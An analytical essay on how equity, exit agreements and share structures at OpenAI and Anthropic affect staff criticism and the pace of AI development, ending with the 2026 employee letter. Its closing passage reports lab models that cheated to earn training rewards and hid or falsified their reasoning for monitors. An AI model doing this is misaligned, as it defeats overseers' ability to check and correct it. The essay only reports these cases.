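Many OpenAI employees didn't want to work at Microsoft in any case. One current employee called it "the biggest and slowest" of the major technology companies. A former employee described the threat to move there as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech, relaying the same interviews, also emphasised the benefits that staff would have lost by moving.

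According to DailyAI, employees were still ready to carry out their threat to leave OpenAI, but they intended to look for jobs at other AI start-ups. This made little difference to the board, because OpenAI would have lost its researchers either way. Microsoft's offer made leaving safer even for those who hoped to find a better job.

Fortune (2023) credited the employees' threat to leave, together with Microsoft's job guarantee, with ending the crisis. That is probably right, but the letter wasn't the only pressure on the directors. Investors were exploring legal action, customers were talking to rival labs, and Sutskever had abandoned the board's majority. The staff also didn't get everything they demanded, since D'Angelo stayed on the board.

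Toner and McCauley concluded from the episode that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). The events support this better as a claim about everyone with money in OpenAI than about its staff, because without Microsoft and Thrive, employees would have had neither a guaranteed job elsewhere nor a share sale to lose.

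Waiting until the sale closed would have removed one source of pressure on the board, but the sale covered only about $1 billion of stock in a company worth $86 billion, so most employees would still have held units whose value could collapse. Waiting also had risks. Toner said the directors feared that Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he got any hint of their plans. Sutskever had wanted Altman removed for at least a year and had been waiting for a board that wasn't obviously friendly to Altman, so he presumably didn't want to miss the chance.

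### Did the letter keep OpenAI moving fast?

Employees could have wanted Altman back for reasons unrelated to how fast OpenAI developed AI, so supporting his return did not necessarily mean supporting a race. The board also said it had dismissed him for reasons other than speed. In video testimony, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). She has also denied that a technical breakthrough frightened the directors. But early press reports described clashes over the speed of development, and Sutskever accused Altman in a memo of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, so safety was at least part of the dispute.

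The choice of chief executive may still have affected OpenAI's pace. Shear had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI, which helped him win over the directors. By insisting on Altman, the staff rejected a leader who would probably have moved more slowly. Some may have wanted speed for its own sake. "We all left these big corporations to move fast and build exciting things," one employee told Business Insider. Someone who felt that way would have opposed a slower OpenAI even if they were paid only a fixed salary.

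If the board had held out, Shear might have been left in charge of a careful company with hardly any researchers. Most of them would have gone to Microsoft or other AI developers, and Altman would have had a new laboratory inside one of the world's richest companies. AI development might have lost some months while they moved, but it probably would not have slowed much after that.

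## The 2024 dispute over exit agreements that put vested equity at risk

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose their vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company and kept that promise secret. It dropped the terms within a week of the first press report, and says it never took anyone's equity under them. The threat gave people a reason to keep quiet rather than a reason to build AI faster, but silence about safety could still help a lab that is racing.

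### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Employees accepted the first condition when OpenAI granted them profit participation units (PPUs). Under the agreement OpenAI adopted in April 2023, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they refused, OpenAI would cancel all their units, even vested ones, as of the day they left, and they would have to return any payouts received since then.

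A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events. The 2023 agreement described nothing beyond that, so even an employee who read it carefully would not have expected a ban on criticism. Employees saw the full terms only when they resigned. The release that OpenAI was using in 2024 included these:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Criticism | No disparaging or derogatory statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no end date and no exception for true ones |
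| Secrecy | No disclosure of the release's terms, except to a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or close family |
| Inside information | No disclosure without written consent from the chief operating officer |
| Breach | OpenAI could recover the units and claim damages and legal costs |
| Disputes | Private arbitration in San Francisco |
| Deadline | Seven days |

In exchange, leavers kept the vested units they already had. The release gave them no severance pay or any other new benefit.

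Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. She could explain the terms to her husband, but she would be in breach if he told a friend.

The 2023 agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release OpenAI sent them expired after seven. Vox reported that one employee asked for another week to review it and OpenAI insisted on seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a company representative said that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

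OpenAI could also cancel the units of a member it removed for cause, or because it decided in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. This is narrower than Vox's reading, which was that OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of anyone it fired. But a company could plausibly call a damaging critic's membership "materially adverse". It is less clear whether OpenAI could have used this power against someone who had already left.

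OpenAI could also buy a former employee's units at fair market value at any time, without her consent. She would then lose any later growth. If OpenAI had bought $3 million of units in mid-2024, when its valuation was $86 billion, she would have missed their rise to about $17 million by October 2025, ignoring dilution.

Some former employees feared they would get nothing. Each time they received units, they had reported a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). They asked OpenAI whether it could buy the units back at that price. Such a filing normally concerns the value on the day of the grant, so it shouldn't have determined a buyout price years later. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell for $0.

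### Why exclusion from tenders could be enough

One departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. Vox reported that OpenAI then sent him new documents that instead threatened to exclude him from any future tender offer, or any other share sale it arranged while it was private, if he didn't sign.

Holders could not sell their units without OpenAI's consent or force it to pay out profits. CNBC noted that no stock market listing was in prospect and that OpenAI had become too expensive for another company to buy. That left tender offers as the only way to turn units into cash soon.

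Suppose a former employee owns units that would fetch $3 million in a tender offer, but OpenAI has excluded her from it. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the company will eventually list or pay out profits, and that her units would then bring her $3 million after discounting for the wait, their expected value to her is about $600,000. If she thinks the chance is one in fifty, it is $60,000. She still owns every unit, so OpenAI could truthfully say that it had taken nothing from her.

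OpenAI's valuation later rose so steeply that a holder who waited would probably have done very well, but nobody deciding whether to sign in early 2024 could have counted on that.

Former employees who signed the exit agreements still faced tighter limits on selling than current employees. In at least two tenders, they could sell at most $2 million of units, compared with $10 million for current employees, and they usually had to wait months longer. Those who had joined competitors were treated as a separate group and sold directly to OpenAI or to buyers it had approved.

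### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the release because he wanted to be free to criticise the company later. TIME valued the equity he risked losing at about $2 million.

On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, the user simeon_c suggested that donors compensate Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo then wrote that he thought he had given up about 85% of his family's net worth. Asked to clarify, he said they had given up $85 for every $15 they kept. If TIME's figure is right, they kept about $350,000.

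He wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it, or what he would want to say. Refusing to sign the exit agreement didn't leave him completely free to speak, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms of the exit agreement in Vox, writing that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI "for the rest of their lives". Altman apologised the next day. He said OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would never do so because someone refused to sign, and that he had not known about the provision allowing it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

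Piper then obtained the documents. Altman had signed the 2023 agreement, which contained the power to cancel units. Kwon had signed an exit letter that plainly told a departing employee she had to sign a release to keep her units.

Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about the clause, since chief executives sign many long contracts written by their lawyers, and this one was more than 50 pages. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the letter was short and the condition was prominent. The switch from threatening to cancel equity to threatening to exclude people from tender offers also suggests that someone at OpenAI understood that equity gave the company leverage over departing employees and wanted to keep using it. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat of exclusion.

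Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, answered questions at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit contract. CNBC (2024) obtained a memo telling former employees that OpenAI would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the contract, which should have protected Kokotajlo's equity too.

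OpenAI released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where it had made the same promise to them. In some emails, it said it was "releasing" the recipient from the clause, but in others it said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from that spring, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements, but found only five who had publicly reported their release. It asked others to come forward, so that the silence of anyone still under the agreement would be easier to notice. One former employee replied that he had hesitated because, although OpenAI had freed him to criticise it, he thought the secrecy clause still barred him from mentioning the non-disparagement agreement. He asked OpenAI for permission and received it.

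OpenAI changed its tender rules a month later. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), it gave current and former employees the same sales limit and let people who worked for competitors join its tenders. It also promised not to enforce the forced buyout clause. Current staff would still have priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. Fortune reported that OpenAI applied the looser rules in its December 2024 sale to SoftBank.

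### The defence OpenAI offered

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never carried out the threat to departing employees' vested equity. A spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". No former employee appears to have publicly shown otherwise. But OpenAI had no need to carry out the threat against people who had already signed because they feared losing their equity.

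OpenAI said it treated former employees who worked for competitors separately because the law required it to give certain information to everyone selling in the same tender. It said that in earlier sales this had included detailed financial data and facts about unannounced deals with Microsoft. OpenAI had an obvious reason not to share such information with someone at a rival lab. It said it separated other former employees so that they wouldn't delay sales by current staff.

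These reasons could justify separate sales, but they don't explain why former employees could sell only a fifth as much as current employees, or why they had to promise not to criticise OpenAI before they could sell at all.

Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only private company to keep wide discretion over share sales. That is a reasonable defence of the tender rules, but the threat to vested equity was much less ordinary. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called it "egregious and unusual" in a statement to Vox.

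### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, which suggests they didn't yet feel safe criticising the company.

They asked labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This wording would cover exclusion from a tender offer as well as cancellation of vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a culture that allowed open criticism.

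Their most disputed demand was that employees be free to publish confidential information when other routes had failed or no adequate anonymous process existed. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that safety staff could then disclose secrets whenever they thought they should. He also feared that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The objection is serious because a lab's secrets can include technical methods that would help a reckless competitor. But it doesn't apply to criticism that reveals no secrets, which OpenAI's release also restricted.

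The dispute then reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements, and a July 1 letter urged the SEC to investigate, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers alleged that the agreements restricted what employees could tell the authorities and made them give up rewards for providing information.

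The 2024 release supports only part of this. It expressly allowed former employees to file charges with government agencies and give them information, but it made them give up any money they might receive as a result. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, so this waiver could have removed a strong reason to come forward. The clause requiring OpenAI's consent before anyone disclosed inside information also had no exception of its own for regulators, which could have confused a reader without a lawyer.

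Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, took up the complaint in a letter to Altman. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how often since 2023 employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities.

### The price of speaking

A hypothetical departing employee has $3 million in vested units and $500,000 in other savings. Her wealth after she leaves depends on whether she signs the exit agreement and how OpenAI responds. In this example, she values her units at a fifth of their sale price if OpenAI excludes her from tender offers.

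| What happens | Her wealth | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| She signs and stays silent | $3.5 million | None |
| She refuses and OpenAI does nothing | $3.5 million | None |
| She refuses and OpenAI excludes her from tenders | $1.1 million | 69% |
| She refuses and OpenAI cancels her units | $0.5 million | 86% |

A departing employee who signed the agreement and later criticised OpenAI could lose more than one who refused to sign. OpenAI could try to recover her units and also claim damages and legal costs, which would put her savings at risk too.

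The threat could work even if OpenAI was unlikely to carry it out. Suppose a departing employee has $3.5 million, including $3 million in OpenAI units, and thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI will cancel the units if she refuses to sign. Her expected loss is $300,000, but she would pay more than that to avoid the risk because she could lose most of her wealth. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1, under which each 1% change in wealth matters equally, she would be as well off with a certain $3.5 million × (1/7)^0.1, or about $2.88 million. She would therefore pay up to about $620,000 to avoid the risk. OpenAI's record of never cancelling anyone's units would have reassured her only if she had known about it and trusted it to continue.

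Some people might have paid less attention to the money. Beth Barnes signed the release when she left OpenAI and later founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In reply to the *Canaries* post, she wrote that financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought they mattered less than confidentiality agreements, labs' informal power over researchers and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to look like neutral experts.

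Barnes's account is useful because she had signed the agreement and stayed in the field, but her case was unusual. She didn't remember ever thinking that OpenAI could take back her equity. She had pledged in 2021 to donate 80% of it, and she sold all of it in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest. A former employee who had read the threat and still held units worth millions of dollars could well have felt differently.

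### How silence could still feed racing

The departing employee stood to lose her $3 million if she criticised OpenAI, however fast the company was moving, so the exit terms did not reward anyone for working faster. A lab that paid its staff only in cash could discourage criticism in the same way by threatening to withhold deferred bonuses.

The threat of cancellation also gave her a far larger financial reason to keep quiet than the risk of lowering OpenAI's valuation did. If a disclosure cut the valuation by 2%, her units would lose $60,000. Cancellation would cost her $3 million, 50 times as much. The threat was aimed at her personally, while a lower valuation would affect every owner.

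Employees' silence can still make it easier for a lab to race. Much of what outsiders know about rushed work at AI labs comes from people who have worked there. Grassley's letter cites one example, a July 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date it had set itself. Employees told the newspaper that the company had "squeezed" the process. If such accounts stay private, a lab can cut testing without losing customers or recruits, or attracting regulators' attention. Its competitors may then have to move faster to keep up, without knowing that it gained time by testing less.

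Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement. In June 2024 he told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. OpenAI could easily have called that derogatory, so if he had signed in April, he would have risked his equity by saying it.

The agreements may also have affected people whose job was to check AI labs. The *Canaries* post listed former OpenAI staff who worked at the American and British AI safety institutes, and questioned whether they could evaluate a company they had promised not to criticise. A commenter doubted this mattered much, since officials have other reasons to avoid attacking particular companies and some must give up their shares anyway. But evaluators should at least be able to tell their employers about such a promise, and the secrecy clause prevented that.

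It is unclear how much racing the terms caused. Barnes pointed out that confidentiality agreements already covered anything an employee had learned on the job, so the ban on criticism mainly extended the restrictions to opinions based on public facts. The release did somewhat more than that, because it also let OpenAI take back a person's equity for revealing inside information. But OpenAI kept its ordinary confidentiality rules after May 2024, and there is no sign that it slowed down once former employees were free to criticise it.

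The terms could also have harmed OpenAI's ability to compete by driving employees away. One employee who resigned that June wrote on the company's internal messaging system that his trust in its leaders was "completely broken", according to CNBC. He asked Altman how anyone could trust him to develop AGI safely when the company had threatened departing staff.

### Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements

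Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024 that his company, too, had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had begun removing them that June because they conflicted with its mission. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could disclose them, and said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

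An Anthropic employee who refused to sign an exit agreement gave up severance pay but kept everything she had earned. By his own account, Leopold Aschenbrenner faced a similar choice at OpenAI, which dismissed him in 2024 shortly before his first equity was due to vest, then offered him nearly $1 million of it if he signed the exit documents. He refused, giving up equity he did not yet own.

The difference matters less to the public. If a lab pays a former employee $200,000 to stay silent about a safety problem, outsiders know no more than if it had threatened to take $200,000 away. But threats are more likely to work on people who need the money, and a lab can make them without spending anything.

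### What the law allows

A court might well have refused to enforce OpenAI's release. A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, and OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. The company could have argued that the units had always depended on signing a release. But the 2023 agreement called for a release of legal claims, and a departing employee could have replied that she never agreed to a lifelong ban on criticism. Barnes wrote that she later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

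The seven-day deadline was also shorter than federal law allows for employees aged 40 or over, who must get at least 21 days to consider giving up age discrimination claims. OpenAI's release included those claims, so that part of it would probably have been unenforceable against those employees.

An unenforceable contract can still keep people quiet. The departing employee in the example would have had to risk $3 million to challenge hers in arbitration, where the loser generally paid both sides' legal fees. Because the arbitration would have been private, a win might not have helped the next person to leave.

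Several laws limit these agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) bars anyone, including private companies, from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the SEC. Whistleblower Network News reported that the whistleblowers' lawyers also relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to the government to report a suspected crime. The SEC has punished companies solely for the wording of their agreements. In 2016 it acted against BlueLinx, a building products company, partly for requiring departing employees to give up whistleblower rewards.

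Since 2022, California has prohibited exit agreements from stopping people from discussing conduct at work that they reasonably believe is illegal. The state also refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, and lawyers told CNBC that OpenAI's treatment of people who had joined rivals could be open to challenge on similar grounds.

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, so they may not help an employee who warns about a dangerous but lawful release. The Right to Warn letter gave this as a reason ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough.

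California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It covers employees of frontier AI developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, and may not retaliate if they do. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

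Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This requirement resembles one of the Right to Warn demands. SB 53 can also help indirectly. It requires these developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, so skipping a promised test could now be illegal.

But SB 53 would not clearly have protected Kokotajlo. It covers reports to officials and managers, while he wanted to speak in public. His charge that OpenAI was racing recklessly was a judgement about the whole company, so it might not have counted as a "specific and substantial" danger. The act also refers to employees without expressly including former employees. This part of the act does not protect an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety, even if she is the first to notice a problem.

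A stock market listing more completely removes a company's control over share sales. Once the lock-up on her shares ends, a former Anthropic employee can sell them through any broker, whatever she has said about the company. Former OpenAI staff still need the company to hold a tender offer and include them. One of them, a researcher named Ho who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) in July 2026 that he was "stressing about what's going to happen" to his vested equity. It made up a huge proportion of his net worth.

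## What staff do when mission and shares conflict

Many Anthropic employees have promised part of their equity to charity, and in July 2026 more than 1,000 people at the leading labs signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development. The pledges show that these employees care about more than getting rich, and the letter suggests the same about its signers. But a person can do both and still want her lab's valuation to rise, and most of the signers risked very little by signing.

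### Anthropic's donation match

Anthropic matches equity that its employees donate to charity. For staff who joined by 2024, it reportedly matches donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. For later recruits, it matches them one to one, on up to a quarter. People who pledged under the older terms reportedly kept the better rate.

An early employee with $10 million of equity could therefore give away $5 million, and Anthropic would add $15 million. A later recruit with the same holding could give $2.5 million, and the company would add another $2.5 million. Neither employee would receive any of the match. Giving may save them some tax, but they would still be richer if they kept their shares, so financial self-interest can't explain the gifts.

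Anthropic's other shareholders pay for the match, because the company either spends cash or issues shares that dilute theirs. The total cost depends on how much staff have pledged. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. It is unclear whether the match will come out of this fund. If the whole match did, the fund could cover about $23 billion of pledges at three to one, or a tenth of all employees' equity.

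The match applies only to gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, which American tax law bars from supporting political candidates. An employee who thinks elections matter most for AI safety might keep her shares to fund campaigns later, so a small pledge is weak evidence of selfishness.

The co-founders have promised more, each pledging to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which makes up nearly all of their wealth. The seven founders named in the prospectus hold about 240 million shares each. At the offer price, their pledges total about $112 billion, and each founder would keep about $4 billion.

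### Does a pledge remove the stake?

A pledge changes who benefits from a rising share price, but the amount of money at stake stays the same until somebody sells the shares. With a match, it can even grow. Suppose an employee has 100,000 shares and the price rises by $10. If Anthropic matches her gift in shares, the gains are:

| What she has pledged | Her own gain | Charities' gain |
|---|---|---|
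| Nothing | $1 million | None |
| A quarter, matched one to one | $750,000 | $500,000 |
| Half, matched three to one | $500,000 | $2 million |

An employee who makes the most generous pledge has half as much personal reason to want a higher share price as she would without the pledge. But if she values a dollar for her chosen charities as much as a dollar for herself, she has two and a half times as much reason overall.

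An employee's incentives may depend more on her colleagues' pledges than on her own. The founders' pledged shares and the Public Benefit Fund together make up about 13% of Anthropic, so if her work adds $5 million to the company's value, about $650,000 of that should eventually go to charitable purposes. Her own $10 million stake, in a company worth $1.4 trillion, gains about $36. Ordinary equity is a weak incentive because of the free-rider problem, but that problem is much smaller for someone who likes the causes her colleagues will support. She would have this incentive even if she owned no shares, so her own pledge adds little to it, and refusing equity would remove little of it.

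An altruistic shareholder should also care about harm to other people, which a selfish one can ignore. In the earlier example of a risky early release, the lab's shareholders gained $14.8 billion on average while everyone else lost $100 billion. If charities were due 13% of that lab, their average gain would be $1.9 billion. Even if each dollar given to charity did ten times as much good as an ordinary dollar, their gain would be worth only $19 billion, which is less than the $100 billion loss, so an employee who wanted to do the most good would oppose the release.

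However, the example assumed a 1% chance of disaster. If the other figures stay the same, she should support the release if she thinks the chance is below about 1 in 400. Nobody can measure the risk of a new model that precisely, so her hopes for the money could easily influence which figure she believes. A pledge may also make this bias harder to notice, because wanting the share price to rise no longer feels greedy.

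Equity may influence an employee who argues for a safety measure that would cost the company money, even if she never thinks about her shares, because people don't notice everything that influences them. A more convincing objection to focusing on equity is that other pressures are stronger. Her friendships, her professional standing and her place among people with inside knowledge also depend on the lab, and would even if it paid her only in cash.

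If a founder transferred pledged shares to a charity that sold them at once, neither the founder nor the charity would gain from those shares if their price later rose. The founders don't need to keep their shares to stay in control, because their votes come from a separate share with no claim on profits. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the controlling vote.

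### Safety groups that depend on Anthropic's shares

If Anthropic's staff become the main donors to AI safety research, funding for the groups that study the company's risks will depend on its share price. One percent of the founders' pledges would come to about $1.1 billion, which could easily exceed these groups' other funding.

Anthropic's share price fell by a third from its first trade to its low the following week, and the value of any promised gift of shares fell with it. A group can protect a gift it has already received by selling the shares immediately, but it can't protect gifts it hopes to get next year, so its leaders may still hesitate to criticise Anthropic or support a rule that would lower the company's value.

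Donors who work at Anthropic may want to fund honest criticism of it, and some of the people best placed to understand AI risk work there. But a research group they fund can hold back criticism without anyone asking it to. Beth Barnes could avoid a conflict of interest by selling her OpenAI equity, but a research group has no equivalent option if most of the available money comes from the companies it studies.

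### Votes for staff without money attached

In its prospectus, Anthropic described a special Class E share for employees other than the co-founders. Class E shares give employees a vote on certain limited matters and no economic rights, so they pay nothing and have no value that rises with the company's. They are one of five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
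| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no four agree, the vote follows the split among Class A holders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that the employees' vote covers "specified protections" and that the Trust has no authority over daily management.

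Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave shareholders no way to override the Trust, according to loops. The Trust had to consent before its share could be converted into ordinary stock, so any way to dismantle the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which the company had not published. Under the new structure, the founders and employees together can override the Trust, according to Mowshowitz.

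This gives the people with the largest personal stakes a way to overrule the trustees, who have none. At the offer price, the founders' shares and employees' options and RSUs were worth about $370 billion, roughly a quarter of the company. If the Trust's directors delayed an important model and the share price fell sharply, employees could try to recover their losses by voting with the founders, which would be much easier than threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

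The same arrangement could also protect the Trust. If the founders need employees' support to overrule it, employees can refuse. Because Class E shares have no economic rights, an employee can sell or donate all her ordinary shares and keep her vote, and she would then be better placed to judge a dispute on its merits. However, the Class E shares date only from the listing, so there is no voting record to show which way employees lean.

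The trustees might not push for slower development in any case. The four trustees Lichtenberg lists are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, though he expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company.

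### The July 2026 letter

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Automated development means using AI systems to do AI research, which could make progress much faster. The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if that later became necessary. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

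By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's saved copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic had 533 signers, about a tenth of the 5,300 employees it had that November. OpenAI had 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and Willison gave it as 1,324 a few days later.

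The signatories included some of the most powerful people in the industry, among them Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had objected to the Right to Warn letter two years earlier, also signed. He wrote that the proposal deserved serious consideration, but hoped the resulting tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

Most employees who signed the letter probably risked nothing. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI's researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI also published a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreeing that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. Anthropic employees had little reason to fear for their jobs, because their chief executive also signed. Meta's signers may have felt less secure, because Mark Zuckerberg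 argued the same day for making superintelligence widely available. Nearly a quarter of all signers hid their names, so some of them evidently expected signing to harm them.

At least four of the seven founders who control Anthropic's Class F vote signed: Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Four are enough to cast that vote, and Amodei also runs the company. They didn't need the government's permission to slow Anthropic down. By signing, they supported a brake on the whole industry, while Anthropic continued to say it would not slow frontier development alone.

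Many signers explained why they wanted everyone to slow down together. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle, an engineer at Anthropic. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no developer was willing to stop on its own. Grace Atwood of Anthropic blamed commercial pressure and complained that everyone gave safety only brief attention before returning to the race. Others worried mainly about competition with China. These explanations fit premise 3, that financial stakes change what staff do, less well than they fit the view that competition would push labs forward regardless of how they paid staff.

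### Would a slowdown for everyone lower the value of shares?

A sceptic can reply that the letter proves little about money, because a rule that binds every lab need not reduce any lab's value relative to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a problem in which "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if they stopped together. If the labs' finances work this way, shareholders should welcome a binding rule, and even a selfish employee might have signed the letter.

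But an employee's wealth depends on the absolute value of her shares. Suppose a rule delays all the labs' profits by two years. If investors discount future money by 10% a year, each lab loses about 17% of its value, even though none falls behind another. An employee with $10 million of shares would lose about $1.7 million, nearly as much as in the earlier example where her lab slowed down alone and lost a fifth of its value.

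A slowdown could offset some of the loss, because it would reduce the risk of an accident that ruined the company. It might save little on computing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's existing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the company might have to pay for much of that whether or not it trained new models. A limit on frontier development would give weaker developers time to catch up, so the leading labs could lose ground even if the limit applied to everyone. But strict rules might keep new competitors out. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines signed despite his concern that many slowdown proposals would put control of AI into a few hands.

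Staff had less to lose from a common rule than from slowing down alone, as the sceptic says, but a common rule would still have cost them money. The better reason to doubt the letter's value as evidence is that it was unlikely to bring about a slowdown. If it raised the chance of the two-year delay by one percentage point, the expected cost to an employee with $10 million of shares was $17,000, and her own signature, one of more than a thousand, accounted for almost none of that. She could sign a letter that went against her financial interests with almost no effect on the value of her shares, just as working late did little to raise it.

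Asking for rules that bind everyone is still reasonable if you believe that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. The letter is evidence that many staff sincerely worry about the speed of AI development, or at least want others to know that they do, but it doesn't show how much money they would give up to slow it.

### Dissent that costs more

Some employees went further that September. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. An employee who resigned with $4 million of a $10 million holding unvested would forfeit that amount, far more than a signature would cost her. But she would keep the other $6 million, so leaving would be easier for her than it was for Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth by refusing OpenAI's exit terms.

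Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, who had signed the July letter, wrote on social media that his company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Someone motivated only by money would be less likely to accuse their own company than to ask for an international agreement. The accuser could lose friends and future jobs, and the company's shares could fall if many customers or officials believed the accusation.

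Fortune's report on the resignation also quotes the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, the people with the largest holdings are the most worried, which is the opposite of what you would expect if equity simply made people complacent. But senior staff may also know more about the risks, so they might be even more worried if they held no equity. Most of them have kept working, which the same source attributed to commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors.

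Shareholders who criticise their own lab may persuade colleagues more easily, because they can point out that caution will cost them money too. Outsiders are harder to convince because they can't easily tell what is good for the company, and some assume that a warning about dangerously powerful AI is advertising.

### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

On November 24, 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two labs no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models cheated to earn training rewards, and others hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring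 them.

Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

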